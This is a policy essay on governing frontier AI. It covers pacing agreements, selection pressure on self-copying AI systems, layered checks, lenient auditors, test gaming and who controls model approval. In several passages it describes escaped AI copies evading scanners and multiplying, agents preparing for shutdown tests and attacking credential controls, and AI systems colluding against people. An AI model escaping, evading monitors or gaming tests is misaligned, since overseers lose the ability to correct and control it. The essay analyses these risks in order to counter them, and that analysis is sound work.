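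In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. It is unsurprising that both companies began with the evaluators, because a company can admit them and lose little ground to a rival that has none, whereas slowing down alone could lose it customers. The White House accord, which Amodei signed seventeen days later, provides for outside evaluation but does not set a pace for progress.

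Slower releases would delay the shift away from aligned agents. In the example where aligned agents leave 5 per cent fewer copies, they lose their majority in the forty-third round. That takes about eleven years if a round is a quarterly release, and 43 years if developers agree to release one generation a year. The aligned agents' share still falls, but longer rounds could also reduce their disadvantage. If cautious models lose customers because checking them takes two extra months, that delay is most of a three-month cycle but only a sixth of a yearly one.

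Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If companies agreed on a pace, they would be deliberately interrupting that progress, so the objection can also be read as a reason for optimism. Keeping every company in the agreement would be difficult. If each of six companies has a 95 per cent chance of honouring it in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all six honour it for five years is about 21 per cent. The agreement would last longer if companies could detect a breach quickly and respond without abandoning it. Governments might also have to approve it, because competition law usually forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell.

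### Getting round the measures

The HUN-REN release warns that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones with more food and fewer competitors. Farmers have unintentionally bred resistant insects in the same way. If a company deletes every unauthorised copy that its scanner recognises, the ones the scanner misses will remain.

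The scan doesn't favour evasive copies over harmless models, which also survive it, but the evasive copies go on multiplying afterwards. Epidemiologists study a similar problem with the number R, which here would be the average number of further copies that an unauthorised copy makes before somebody removes it. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. Starting from 100 escaped copies with R at 0.8, the expected total is

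100 + 80 + 64 + … = 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500.

So control doesn't have to be absolute to end an outbreak, but each new copy is another chance for an evasive variant to appear. If one copy in 10,000 changes in a way that raises its R above 1, the 400 new copies give about a 4 per cent chance of at least one such variant. With R at 0.98, the outbreak still dies out on average, but only after 4,900 new copies, which raises the chance to about 39 per cent. Control that barely keeps R below 1 therefore leaves a much higher risk of an evasive variant, which supports a weaker version of the warning.

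Several different checks are safer than one. Doctors treat tuberculosis with a combination of drugs because a bacterium that resists one of them is usually vulnerable to another. If one copy in 10,000 can get past a check, about 100 in a million will. If a second check fails equally often but independently of the first, the expected number that gets past both is 0.01. Hendrycks likens such safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The signatories of the accord plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which could spread good methods. But if they all adopt the same tests, a copy that gets past one signatory's tests will get past the others' too.

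AI companies could also satisfy a test, as Volkswagen did, without doing what it was meant to encourage. Hendrycks gives the older example of a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for pulling a drowning child from the Seine. The dog went on to rescue more and more children, and people eventually realised that it was pushing them in. Auditing companies' compliance with their own frameworks could similarly favour frameworks that promise little.

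The auditors are under selection too, because developers hire them. Suppose strict and lenient auditors start with equal numbers of contracts. Each year developers renew 80 per cent of their contracts with strict auditors and 95 per cent of those with lenient ones. Developers who don't renew choose a new auditor in proportion to the contracts each kind has kept. After ten years the strict auditors hold about 15 per cent of the contracts, though no auditor has become more lenient. Rules against financial conflicts, such as those in Illinois, don't prevent this. Licensing would help if the government withdrew licences from careless auditors, but under the federal draft developers would still choose among the licensed ones. The problem would go away if a regulator assigned auditors to developers.

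TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that the Illinois bill would make private auditors reach highly subjective judgements. WTOP News reports that this was a point of contention in the legislature. A precise checklist would address the objection, but a company can learn to satisfy a checklist more easily than it can satisfy an experienced inspector who asks unexpected questions.

An agent that plans can also prepare for a test that none of its predecessors has faced, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do. Rana and Singh want developers to specify shutdown tests in advance, which stops a company from choosing an easier test after seeing the results. But a published test may end up in the next model's training data. Developers could publish the pass mark and keep the test situations secret. They could also rely more on controls that work whatever the agent intends, such as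 denying it the credentials it would need to rent a computer. A skilled agent might attack those controls, but an observer could catch the attack, which is harder to hide than an intention.

### Who does the selecting?

Anyone who controls which AI systems people may copy can bring about a wide range of outcomes, and so has power. People who want power will therefore want that position. Centralised control could stop selection from spreading power-seeking AI systems, but still give the same power to an ambitious official or company.

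Kulveit and colleagues worry about a milder form of this problem, in which citizens live on payments from the state. They also worry that a state that protects people from harmful cultural change would gain influence over what those people may say and think. Hendrycks worries that a repressive regime could build its own values into advanced AI and use it to watch the population. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI systems, with human help, act together against any system that tries to dominate the rest. This works only if no system is stronger than all the others combined, and he acknowledges that the systems might collude against people.

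Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, defend early regulation with the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The principle is a good answer to anyone who wants proof before acting. Preparing for the worst is harder to apply as a rule, because central control also has a worst outcome, a government that nobody can ever remove, and the rule doesn't settle which outcome to fear more. The Rio wording at least requires a comparison, because it refers to cost-effective measures.

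*Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, argues that policies that address only the behaviour of AI systems will miss the most important early stages of the transfer of power, because companies and states control the systems and have their own incentives. This is a reason to regulate the controllers too. The paper also opposes unnecessary guardrails on AI capabilities and technical blocks on communication between AI systems. However, the message board behind the Hugging Face attack suggests that some of those blocks are necessary.

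One way to limit the controller's power is to let it refuse models but not decide what anyone builds instead or what goals the approved systems have, so that it can bring about fewer outcomes. Governments could also divide the work, with one body licensing models, another choosing auditors, and courts hearing appeals. If each of three bodies can block a release, a dangerous model reaches the public only when all three miss the danger. However, any one of them can block a harmless model, perhaps as a favour to a competitor. Dividing control also works against the central authority that Müller and colleagues want, although separate bodies could enforce a single rule on copying.

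The measures below run from a change to one model to a change in the conditions for every developer.

| Measure | What it would change | If agents' goals drive the growth of power | If selection drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain one model | That model's motives and habits | Removes the cause in every copy, provided the training reaches the motive | Other models can take its place |
| Inspect models internally before release | Which models reach customers | May expose a plan before the agent can act on it | Removes the faults inspectors recognise and leaves those they miss |
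| Sign every copy and keep the means to revoke it | What anyone can copy | Makes escape harder, though a capable agent may attack the controls | Keeps unauthorised lineages small, but doesn't stop companies selling bold agents |
| Require annual independent audits | What a developer gains by neglecting or misreporting risks | Leaves the agent's goals alone, but may lead its developer to find them | Favours careful developers if bad findings lose a company money or customers |
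| Tax automated production and require human oversight | What a company gains by replacing people | Limits the money and decisions within an agent's reach | Weakens the pressure to hand over control, but increases the reward for evasion |
| Agree on a pace for all developers | How often models compete, and how much a delay costs | Gives researchers time to find and correct dangerous motives | Slows the spread of bold agents and may shrink their advantage |
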